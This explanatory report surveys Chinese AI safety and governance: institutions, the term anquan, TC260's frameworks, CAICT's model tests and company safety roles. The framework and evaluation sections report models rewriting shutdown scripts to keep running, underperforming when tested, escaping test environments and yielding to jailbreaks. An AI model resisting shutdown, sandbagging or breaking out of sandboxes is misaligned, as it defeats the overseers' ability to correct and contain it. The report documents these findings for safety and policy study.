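# Chinese researchers and institutions in AI safety and governance

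## What counts as AI safety and governance work in China

AI safety is work to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. AI governance consists of the laws, standards, company rules and agreements that steer how people build and use AI. Chinese citizens and institutions work on both. Engineers at AI companies test models before release, university groups study how to make AI systems follow their designers' intentions, and think tanks draft advice for ministries. A few independent organisations, along with Chinese people working abroad, connect discussions in China with those elsewhere. Their work matters outside China because Chinese companies build some of the world's most capable AI models and let anyone download many of them.

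The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit in Britain, sets out a widely shared classification of AI risks. Its second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use (such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons), malfunctions, and systemic risks such as effects on jobs. It classes loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, as a malfunction. China nominated a member of the report's advisory panel. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University served as senior advisers, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an independent organisation in Beijing, was one of the writers. Taking part did not commit them or their government to the findings, but it means that some Chinese experts work with the same list of risks as their foreign colleagues. Chinese policy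 documents include these risks under a much broader term.

### Anquan

The Chinese term *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" (protection from accidents and unintended harm) and "security" (protection from enemies and attackers). It also includes political security, meaning the protection of Communist Party rule. Translators differ in how they render it in English. DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank’s “AI Security White Paper” (Excerpts)* (2019) uses "security", although the white paper's discussion begins with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which concern machines that harm people. The translation in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* uses "safety/security" throughout, which is clumsy but probably more accurate.

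In Chinese, a chatbot filter that blocks criticism of the Party and one that blocks instructions for making a nerve agent are both *anquan* work. In English, most people would call the first censorship and only the second AI safety. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) describe three Chinese bodies whose tests range from output the government considers harmful to the national image to advice on creating dangerous chemicals, though they note that the quality of these tests is sometimes unclear.

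The main Chinese standard for generative AI has the same mixture. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated an early version and counted more than 30 risks in it. That version covers algorithmic bias, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement, and also includes guidelines on how a model should answer questions about China's political system. The version that took effect in November 2025 lists 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top, according to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. A body that helped draft the standard also helped write a set of sample questions that treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

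Sceptics conclude that when Chinese officials say "AI safety", foreigners hear what they want to hear. China Media Project points out that 10 of the 17 companies that signed a much-praised safety pledge in December 2024 had also contributed to the standard. A commentary in The Strategist, an Australian policy journal, goes further, arguing that the official definition ranks the regime's security above human wellbeing. HRIC's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) cites research that found a growing number of political requirements in China's technical standards for generative AI.

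That is good evidence that much anquan work is censorship, but weaker evidence that the rest is for show. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* collects warnings about AI that Chinese scientists gave in Chinese, many of them in speeches to purely domestic audiences, where they could hardly have been meant to impress foreigners. State bodies have also started to take these risks a little more seriously. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepts loss of control as a risk but ranks it a medium-to-low priority because it seems unlikely in the near term. In February 2026, a think tank under the industry ministry added frontier risks to its safety benchmark. A Chinese "safety" score or job title is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which harms it covers.

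### How close Chinese models are to the frontier

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Users can access a closed model only through an interface that the developer controls. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities, risks, tests and safeguards. Outsiders often have little other evidence of how carefully a company prepared a release.

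Open weights change what safety work can achieve. Users can adapt an open model to their needs and collaborate on it easily, but they can also strip out its guardrails, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). A developer cannot recall a copy that is already on someone else's computer. Many of China's most advanced models are open in this sense. *Red Lines* (2026), an American report on the national-security risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers of highly capable open-weight systems.

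On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model in the world was a Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. It was 93 days behind the best closed models on public sale, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka measured the gap from the date when a closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, first matched Kimi's score on an index that combines many tests. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

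The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so Kimi's was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. Willison (2026) records in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that paying customers had been using the model since 23 October, and the lag was 52 days counted to that date. The comparison also leaves out unreleased models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

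Other tests give longer gaps:

- In May 2026 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 about 8 months behind leading American models. Two of its nine benchmarks used questions that developers could not have seen.
- AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's testing institute, found two Chinese models 4 to 7 months behind on hacking skills. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months.
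- In October 2026 the research group behind Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, 6 to 7 months behind on the same kind of skill.

The measured gap seems to depend a good deal on whether the test questions are secret. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. One likely reason is that developers tune their models to tests they can see. The studies cover different models at different dates, so averaging their results would be misleading, but "about three months behind" is probably at the optimistic end of the range. The gap may also widen. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, mentions a lag of up to nine months, under pressure from American export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation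 (training one model on another's output).

Even a nine-month lag is short compared with the time it takes to make laws. If an American model gains a dangerous ability this winter, a Chinese model will plausibly have it before the end of next year, perhaps with open weights. Testing and safeguarding that Chinese model will then have effects well beyond China.

### Who does the work

Most of the examples in this table come from *China-related AI safety and governance*, a guide by the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours.

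| Kind of institution | Examples | Typical safety or governance work |
|---|---|---|
| Company | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, Tencent, Alibaba's Qwen team | Testing and safeguarding its own models, legal compliance, contact with regulators |
| University | Peking University's Alignment and Interaction Research Lab; groups at Tsinghua and Fudan | Published research, training of students |
| State-backed laboratory | Shanghai AI Laboratory, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Research on large models, safety tests, conferences |
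| Think tank | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance | Policy advice, draft standards, safety tests |
| Independent organisation | Concordia AI, Intellisia Institute | Reports and newsletters, meetings between experts |

The categories overlap. Nearly all Chinese universities and think tanks have some tie to the government, and Singer and colleagues describe academics as a main channel through which policy ideas reach the leadership. One person can also hold several roles. For example, Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory and chairs the AI safety working group of TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards.

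### From a few scientists to the head of state

Singer and colleagues trace the Chinese concern with catastrophic AI risk to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. It reached official policy in 2021, when the science ministry published ethical norms that called for AI to remain under human control. The binding rules of the next two years, on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, dealt more with politically sensitive content. In 2023 leading Chinese academics signed an international statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and China signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit in Britain. A Party plenum in July 2024 set the goal of a supervision system for AI safety. In February 2025 several institutions launched CnAISDA, a network that calls itself China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.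 Singer and colleagues suspect that the government backed it largely to take part in international talks. The same year, the leadership spoke for the first time of "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI. The headlines of Concordia AI's newsletter show more activity in 2026: a US–China dialogue on AI in May, Xi Jinping's first appearance at the country's main AI conference in July, and in September a warning about loss of control from the AI regulator and a third edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework. For most of this period, economic growth remained a more urgent aim than AI safety.

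### The 80,000 Hours case for engagement

The best-known argument for choosing this field, for people outside China or Chinese graduates with other options, comes from 80,000 Hours. The organisation has close links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. It first made the argument in 2018, in *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*, and has since written a separate guide to AI. The argument covers only one part of the field, coordination between China and the West.

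The argument starts from the claim that safety is a global public good. If a country makes advanced AI less likely to cause a catastrophe, everyone benefits, but that country alone bears the drawbacks, such as slower progress at home. Economists expect such goods to be undersupplied. Competition makes the problem worse because a developer who wants to be first has a reason to cut corners. 80,000 Hours cites the protection of the ozone layer as proof that countries can supply such goods when they try. It also concedes in its notes that racing is not inevitable, since a company that enters a market second can learn from the leader's research, and law and liability restrain recklessness in other industries.

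80,000 Hours also argues that coordination between Washington and Beijing will not happen by itself. Its guide cites the ideological distance between the two governments and power transition theory, which holds that conflict is more likely when a dissatisfied challenger becomes as powerful as a dominant state. Scholars dispute whether the theory is sound and whether it fits these two countries, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges. But the argument does not depend on the theory, because two governments that distrust each other need somebody to work out what they could agree on and how each could verify the other's compliance.

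The guide cites growing Chinese interest in safety as a sign that progress is possible, but says how much is "highly uncertain."

The last claim is that few people do this work, so each extra person counts for more. 80,000 Hours guessed that fewer than 1,000 people worldwide worked full-time on AI governance and that under 10% of them worked on coordination between China and the West, which gives a ceiling of about 100. The 10% is based on an October 2021 count at two Western organisations, where 3 of 60 staff members and affiliates (5%) worked on topics related to China. Three people are too few to support a precise estimate. The guide now discusses events of 2025 and 2026, but the estimate still dates from 2021, before ChatGPT and most of the history above. It also leaves out most of the people in the table, such as an engineer in Hangzhou who makes a Chinese model harder to misuse, because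 they don't work on coordination with the West.

A field may also be small because governments leave little room for outsiders. In that case, one more person may find nothing useful to do, and the shortage of people would be a warning. 80,000 Hours does not dismiss this possibility. It argues that someone can have a large effect only if four things are true: the person is in a position to influence key decisions when they are made; the person has the judgement to push them the right way; AI turns out to have very large upsides or downsides; and coordination is achievable but would not have happened anyway. The guide gives no probabilities for these conditions. If each had a 50% chance of being true, independent of the others, the chance of all four being true would be one in sixteen.

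80,000 Hours forecasts that the median person on this career path will have little impact. It still recommends the path to people who suit it, because the rare successes could have a very large effect and because expertise on China is useful in other careers. The case for the path looks weaker if the work can also do damage, which 80,000 Hours accepts as a real possibility. It says the whole assessment comes from "a shallow investigation".

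## How think tanks and policy scholars feed into Chinese AI rules

China has no general AI law. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet and data, writes most of the binding rules on AI and usually issues them jointly with several ministries. Experts at think tanks, universities and companies do much of the technical work behind these rules. For now, someone who wants to change how Chinese companies build AI will probably have more success through a regulator or standards committee than through the legislature.

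### From a scholar's paper to a binding rule

Besides journal articles, Chinese policy scholars write internal reports, which are short, unpublished memos that a university or think tank sends to a ministry or Party office. If a senior leader writes a comment on a memo, the officials below have to respond, and many universities reward the scholar who wrote it. Outsiders rarely see the memo or the comment, so claims that a particular scholar has influence are hard to check.

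The influence of expert committees is easier to document. After the national AI plan of 2017, committees under the science ministry wrote principles for AI ethics and governance. Sheehan's mid-2026 guide to the bureaucracy, *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, traces some of the language in China's Global AI Governance Initiative to their work.

An idea is more likely to make it into Chinese AI rules once TC260, the standards committee, takes it up. TC260 works under the CAC and has published an edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. Each edition lists risks and countermeasures. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found that the second edition's acknowledgments include leading laboratories, universities and companies, among them Alibaba and Huawei. Staff at these institutions can propose text directly.

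Companies don't have to follow the framework. But Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that regulators can measure companies against it, according to 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026).

Technical standards have quickly followed each edition. In January 2025, four months after the first edition, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Standards for labelling AI-generated content were in force by that October. Ten days after the second edition, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. Such standards get much of their force from the CAC, which makes companies register AI models and run the tests specified in the standards before release.

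Zhou Bowen leads WG9, which TC260 created in March 2026 as its first working group solely on AI safety. Zhou's Shanghai AI Laboratory has its own framework for frontier risks. The vice-chairs come from CAICT (the industry ministry's think tank), the national cybersecurity emergency centre, a police research institute and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which foreign security researchers have linked to the Ministry of State Security. According to AI Safety in China, Zhou called at the first meeting for work on frontier risks before they appear. The priorities TC260 published four days later were more practical and included safeguards for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), human-like chatbots and personal data.

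TC260 then published a 90-page report on agents that lists 11 threats and proposes eight new standards. TC260 wants six of the standards within one or two years, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. An accepted idea probably takes about that long to become a finished standard, though labelling went faster.

The last step is a regulation, which the Cyberspace Administration of China normally publishes first as a draft for comment. The 2023 draft rules on generative AI would have made companies guarantee that their training data was truthful and accurate, while the final version requires them to take effective measures to improve it. In an interview cited by the ChinAI newsletter, Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, explains how experts shaped the amendments.

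The December 2025 draft rules on AI companions changed in a similar way after a comment period. The draft required a human to take over in high-risk situations, such as when a user expressed thoughts of suicide. The final text, issued in April 2026, requires only "necessary intervention measures" and contact with a guardian or emergency contact. The CAC also narrowed the rules to services that provide continuous emotional interaction, but it made them stricter for minors by banning virtual partners.

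Ideas can stall at any of these points. Scholars debate AI governance intensely, but much of the debate seems to have little influence on policy, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Other ideas enter a framework before regular tests for them exist. In September 2026 Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, said that China still lacked regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of guardrails, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Chinese rules also don't require frontier developers to regularly red-team their models, or attack them to find weaknesses, according to Zhang. The system relies mainly on researchers' ethics and on timely reports to the government.

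The evidence that experts change the wording of rules already under way is stronger than the evidence that they get new rules started. For someone choosing a job, this probably favours institutions that help draft rules over those that mainly publish papers.

### What the ministries want

The table below relies mostly on Sheehan's guide. The aims are partly inferred from what each body does, and Sheehan warns that bureaucratic turf wars are very hard for outsiders to understand.

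| Body | Main aims in AI policy | Part in making rules |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration (CAC) | Keep control of online content; more recently, also limit cyberattacks, psychological harm and risks from agents | Writes and enforces most binding rules; supervises TC260 |
| National Development and Reform Commission (the planning commission) | Spread AI through the economy; secure computing power and data | Coordinates the ministries; leads the national "AI+" plan |
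| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Get AI into industry, with standards companies can apply | Co-signs the CAC's rules; supervises CAICT |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Strengthen Chinese science; end dependence on foreign "chokepoint" technologies | Advises the leadership; funds major projects |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Give China a large role in global governance, mainly through the UN | Leads AI diplomacy through its arms control department |
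| Ministry of State Security | Protect China from foreign intelligence services and cyberattacks | Takes part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities; issues public warnings |

The planning commission's role is the least visible. After ChatGPT's debut, the leadership apparently asked the commission to coordinate AI policy but never announced this. Since mid-2023 it has been the second signatory on key regulations. An expert whom China Media Project interviewed after the July 2024 Party plenum described the same shift, saying that leaders had stopped treating AI governance as mainly a public opinion issue they could leave to the CAC and had begun to treat it as a matter of national power.

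Responsibility for a proposal can also pass from one ministry to another before it becomes a rule. The science ministry led the early push for mandatory ethics reviews of AI research, but the industry ministry led the final regulation, which it issued with nine other bodies in April 2026. Universities, research institutes and companies must now have ethics committees that review projects before they start. The draft had required this only "where conditions permit". CAICT and another standards institute are writing the detailed procedures, which will determine how much the committees can do.

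The Ministry of State Security has become more vocal about AI security. In March 2026 it published the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which gave safety advice on OpenClaw, an AI agent that had spread rapidly in China. On 13 September a government outlet published an essay by the minister, Chen Yixin, about advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. He wrote that they could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure and called for comprehensively strengthening AI security, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

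Like foreign safety researchers, Chen worries about AI-enabled cyberattacks, but in the essay the danger comes from a foreign rival. Attention from a security ministry can bring money and urgency to testing, but it may also lead to more secrecy about the results.

### What the staff do, and who gets hired

CAICT probably does the most varied work. Its staff draft standards, test models, write long reports on risk and help run the industry's voluntary safety commitments. In early 2026 they worked with university researchers to find and patch a vulnerability in OpenClaw. CAICT's close ties to the government extend to individual reports. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* translates a report by four people affiliated with CAICT, an industry alliance, the industry ministry and the police ministry. CAICT is also a member of CnAISDA. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious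 About AI Safety?* explains that this coalition spared the government from choosing between rival institutions.

The two centres at Tsinghua University are further from day-to-day regulation. Their researchers spend much of the week on briefing papers and meetings with foreign experts, and may never work with a technical standard. The Institute for AI International Governance studies public policy and global rules. Its dean, Xue Lan, chaired the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance. The Center for International Security and Strategy treats AI as an issue in relations between major powers. In February 2026 both centres helped organise a workshop on AI-driven crises on the sidelines of the Munich Security Conference.

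Fudan University's governance centre in Shanghai also publishes on international questions. After President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, a commentary from Fudan University (2026) described the long-term prospects for US-China cooperation on AI as promising.

The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance combines policy work with engineering. Its staff built a tool for checking the security of OpenClaw. Its head, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led a report for the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. They and about 40 other experts proposed that countries share early warnings and agree on emergency procedures, including suspending risky experiments and halting model deployment. The official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI and left out AI safety.

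These institutions mainly want people with a master's degree or doctorate in law, public policy, international relations or a technical subject. The work also requires fluency in official Chinese, which has its own conventions.

Citizenship matters even more. CAICT is a public institution, and the national recruitment rules for such institutions list Chinese nationality as the first requirement. Hiring a foreigner takes special approval. Universities employ foreign researchers, but internal reports and closed drafting meetings are largely reserved for citizens. China does not recognise dual nationality, so a Chinese researcher who takes a foreign passport mostly gives up these ways of influencing policy. For non-citizens, a joint project like Ó hÉigeartaigh's is a more realistic way to contribute.

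### Loss of control in three editions of the framework

TC260 has rewritten its AI Safety Governance Framework twice, so readers can follow a single idea across the editions. In the first edition (September 2024), TC260 said it could not rule out that a future AI system would acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. It listed this scenario alongside job losses and the electricity use of data centres as a "derivative" risk, meaning an indirect effect on society or the environment.

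In the framework's second edition, from September 2025, TC260 added the possibility that an AI system's intelligence could leap suddenly before the system starts to seek power. It also made preventing loss of control a governing principle. As countermeasures, it proposed that people keep the final decision at critical stages and that extreme situations might call for circuit breakers or "one-click control".

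Influential scholars then explained the changes to Chinese readers. Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology considered the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important updates. In a commentary on the CAC's website, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called the new emphasis on human control a "major leap", according to China Daily. Such commentaries are not legally binding, but they help companies guess what the regulator will ask for next.

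Official guidelines issued eight months later, in May 2026, included measures similar to those in the framework's second edition. The CAC and other agencies told developers of agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and said users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. The guidelines also list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. The framework may not have caused these similarities, since agents had become a political issue anyway after OpenClaw.

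By September 2026 TC260 was describing part of the danger as already present. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has a section on defects in AI models themselves, which covers hallucination (made-up output) and now also unexpected behaviour. Models may take system permissions without authorisation, deceive testers, hide their abilities or refuse instructions. A box gives examples from industry reports:

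- Some models refused to stop after a shutdown command and changed or disabled the shutdown script.
- Some performed worse on purpose, or concealed what they had done, when they noticed that they were in a test.
- Some broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to raise their scores.

TC260 names no models or companies, but the last example resembles an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A month later, a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got around the restrictions of a British government test environment.

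TC260 also writes in the preface that AI has begun to accelerate its own improvement, and asks whether people will be able to foresee and control its speed and direction. The principle on loss of control now mentions agents first and ends with a commitment to keep AI under human control at all times. A new appendix covers managing the risks of agents.

This is a real change in what an official Chinese body accepts as true. But the examples are second-hand, so they don't show that Chinese testers have looked for the same behaviour in Chinese models. TC260 also calls innovation and development the "first priority" in the opening paragraph of the principles. In The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, doubts that either the Chinese or the American government is ready for a loss-of-control incident.

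### CAICT's model tests

CAICT has tested Chinese models since April 2024. It works with the AI Industry Alliance, which recruits companies to take part. In the 2026 round, companies register their models, and CAICT tests them in June and July, then issues certificates and publicises the results.

The most detailed published results come from July 2025, when CAICT tested how safely 15 open-source models write software. Nine came from Alibaba, four from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. Testers asked the models to write code from a description, rewrite existing code and explain code in words. They looked for both mistakes and help with attacks. CAICT rated one model as a controllable risk, three as low risk, nine as medium and two as high.

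AI Safety in China reports individual figures that are more alarming than "medium" suggests. Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without any changes. When testers used advanced techniques to bypass safeguards, models refused less than 40% of the time. Models resisted requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes in 53.7% of cases.

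CAICT withheld the names of the models in most of its published results, so a company that runs one of the nine Alibaba models can't tell whether it is using one of the two high-risk ones. Anonymity probably helps CAICT recruit participants, since few companies would risk a bad public rating. But it removes most of the commercial pressure to improve, and outside researchers can't check the ratings or follow a model over time.

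The original 2024 benchmark covered models' "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", but the results CAICT published during 2025 covered only hallucination and coding. All 15 models in its hallucination test had error rates above 10%.

In February 2026, CAICT added frontier risks including deception, loss of control and the misuse of AI in dangerous fields, but the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of them. The year's first results dealt with agents that run on users' own devices. These agents rarely produced harmful text, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

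### Control, speed and catastrophic risk

In November 2025, the think tank CAICT published a report that ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority, two months after TC260 had made preventing it a governing principle. CAICT sorted risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. Loss of control scored very high on severity and low on the other two. A data leak from a customer service chatbot is less severe but much more likely, so it ranked higher, at medium priority. CAICT still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control.

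The two documents are compatible because TC260 was listing what could go wrong, while CAICT was deciding what to work on first. They also answer to different ministries. But if CAICT's method doesn't let severity outweigh a low near-term likelihood, the worst risks get attention only when they are close, which may be too late to build the tests. The incidents in TC260's third edition also make the 2025 estimate of likelihood look out of date.

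Lee (2026) offers a broader explanation in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank concerned with technological competition. Lee argues that the main debate in China is between control and speed. In Lee's view, Chinese officials mostly debate how firmly the state should supervise AI while the country develops it as fast as it can, and few ask whether to slow down. This fits Lee's account of September 2026, when the foreign ministry dismissed an American proposal for a coordinated slowdown as "fearmongering" and Xi Jinping told the American side in Washington that AI must stay under human control.

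The changes to the companion rules also fit this pattern, because the CAC relaxed requirements that were expensive for industry and tightened those that were politically easy to defend. The counterexamples come mostly from experts. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), wants the central government to have the power to suspend dangerous AI projects, and Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's report has a similar proposal.

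Public debate is also a poor guide to what people in China think. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) attributes the quietness of that debate to "control, not consent". A scholar who favours a slowdown may have said so in an internal report or decided not to write it down.

In November 2026, the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, went further than most official texts by publishing a warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The article doesn't call for slower development, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view instead of a change in policy. Lee's description therefore still seems about right,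 although the control side of the debate now includes controlling the AI system itself as well as what it says.

### Plans for a national AI law

The State Council, China's cabinet, announced plans for an AI law in 2023. In later plans, the legislature was vaguer about the law and did not treat it as urgent. Scholars have meanwhile written complete drafts of their own, which have no official status.

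CASS has proposed a "Model Law" and updated it repeatedly, with Zhou among the leaders of the work. In early 2026 the group outlined a fourth version that would require developers to monitor and prevent catastrophic failures, including loss of control. The CUPL group published its own draft law in 2024 and has since called for safety standards, early warnings and accountability for extreme risks. The two groups increasingly share members and ideas. In April 2026 scholars at Nanjing University proposed a 13-page "basic law", less than half as long as the other two. It would leave most details to later regulations.

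Two articles in state media argued in April 2026 that AI changes too fast for a single law, and one said that conditions were "not ripe". Zhou replies that the current mix of principles, sector rules and low-level regulations is poorly coordinated and weakly enforced, but concedes that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether China needs a comprehensive law.

The official position has moved somewhat since then. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, said at a UN meeting that China was speeding up its research into broader AI legislation. Concordia AI reported new expert drafts in October. In early November officials described plans for safety standards covering AI from development to deployment, and for legislation on data, computing power and important uses of AI, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026),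 a digest of reports by Bloomberg and others. Those reports give no timetable and don't mention Zhou's proposed power to suspend development.

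## Safety and policy jobs inside Chinese AI companies

China has no law yet on when a company must hold back a dangerous model, so the company's own staff and managers make most of that decision. Outsiders could see little of how they made it until the autumn of 2026, when several leading companies published external tests, released weights in stages or deliberately weakened risky abilities. These cases show fairly well which jobs matter at each point in a release, but much less clearly whether the people in those jobs caused the changes.

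### What the jobs involve

Safety researchers and engineers do the most technical work. The 80,000 Hours guide lists three subjects: alignment (getting a model to do what its designers intend), robustness (keeping it reliable under attack or in unfamiliar situations) and interpretability (working out what happens inside it). Red-teamers try to find prompts that defeat the model's safeguards before outsiders do, and measure how much the model would help someone trying to break into a network or make a poison.

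Content compliance staff maintain the banks of test questions that the main standard requires, tune filters, and check the model's answers about politics. HRIC notes that political requirements now affect how companies design and operate AI systems, so this work now goes beyond filtering the finished product. Compliance staff probably have more power to delay a launch than safety researchers do. A company can't legally offer a chatbot to the Chinese public without going through the regulator, but no rule requires it to test whether the chatbot resists being switched off.

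Lawyers and risk managers turn rules and promises into internal procedures that specify, among other things, who has to sign off before a release. Policy staff work further from the product. Tencent and Alibaba run in-house think tanks, the Tencent Research Institute and AliResearch, which publish reports on technology and regulation and bring company staff together with scholars and officials. A researcher there is unlikely to stop the release of a particular model but may influence the wording of a standard that every Chinese developer has to meet. The employer has a commercial interest in that wording, so the reports are not neutral advice.

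Technical posts are more open to foreigners than policy posts. 80,000 Hours mentions recent recruitment efforts and the K visa, which China introduced in October 2025 for foreign scientists and engineers. It advises people to build a track record first, at a top graduate school or a major AI safety or technology company in any country. It also warns that a safety researcher needs leaders who already care about the risks, because it is hard for an employee to change leaders' minds. If the leaders are indifferent, the researcher may only help the company build more powerful models sooner.

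### Training data and the legal filing

Staff can first affect a model's safety when they choose what it learns. Tencent limited the cybersecurity data in Hy4's training to make the model less useful for cyberattacks and harmful biological research, as Chang reports in *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (2026). Moonshot reduced the cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Thorbecke's Bloomberg column *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

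For an open-weight model, this has an advantage over a filter because users can't recover an ability the model never learned just by removing its guardrails, although someone with enough data and computing power could train it in. But the same knowledge helps defenders find and fix vulnerabilities, and programmers pay for models that understand security. Safety researchers therefore need the agreement of the team that builds the model. The model may lose less than that team fears, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the highest-scoring open-weight model in early December. Thorbecke gives no figure for how much cyber ability it lost.

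If a model fails the tests for the legal filing, compliance staff can send it back for more training or add stricter filters. Some company scientists also do policy work without holding policy jobs. In 2025, researchers from DeepSeek and Alibaba publicly criticised the filing system, describing it as fast-growing but opaque to developers, and warned that exemptions for open-source AI could create risks if nobody monitored them. This account comes from a cryptocurrency site's summary, CoinCentral's *DeepSeek Calls for Greater Transparency in China's Growing AI Oversight* (2025), so the details may be unreliable.

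### Safety tests

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on "systemic" risks, which covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek's testers are to measure what a model can do, what it tends to do, and how well the safeguards work, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). The difference between ability and tendency matters because a model may know how to deceive people but hardly ever do it. The two also need different remedies, such as removing knowledge to limit an ability and changing the model's behaviour to correct a tendency.

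The company used to keep the results of such tests private. In September 2025, DIGITIMES relayed a South China Morning Post report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of frontier risks. DeepSeek did not comment, and the evaluation's scope and date did not become public. If the report is right, DeepSeek's staff were testing for these risks more than a year before the company published its policy.

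Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) gives a much fuller account. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment for a fee that did not depend on the results. Concordia AI designed, ran and interpreted the tests, and DeepSeek did not review or revise the findings. Concordia AI tested the model with and without guardrails and compared it with its April predecessor and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

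They found V4 Pro less capable of dangerous tasks than the best open and closed models in every area they tested. It could help a user find and exploit software vulnerabilities but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests and might help with laboratory troubleshooting. It rewrote shutdown scripts to keep itself running in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. Attackers who adapted their prompts to the model's defences cut its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, while guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points.

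The 40% doesn't predict how often V4 Pro would resist a real operator, because Concordia AI found that the model often recognised well-known shutdown tests as tests, which may have changed its behaviour in either direction. The testers also worked only through DeepSeek's interface, so they didn't test what a user could do by retraining a downloaded copy. The gap between 40% and 12% is still informative, because someone who downloads the model gets the version without DeepSeek's guardrails.

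In October, a Chinese safety group had described similar weaknesses in DeepSeek's latest model. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), the model had better safety controls than earlier versions but could disable shutdown software, exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks.

Judging by its version number, V4 Pro 0813 appears to have been released on 13 August. Concordia AI published its report on 26 November, so the test probably came too late to affect that release, but it can affect the next one. The model's safety had already improved substantially since April.

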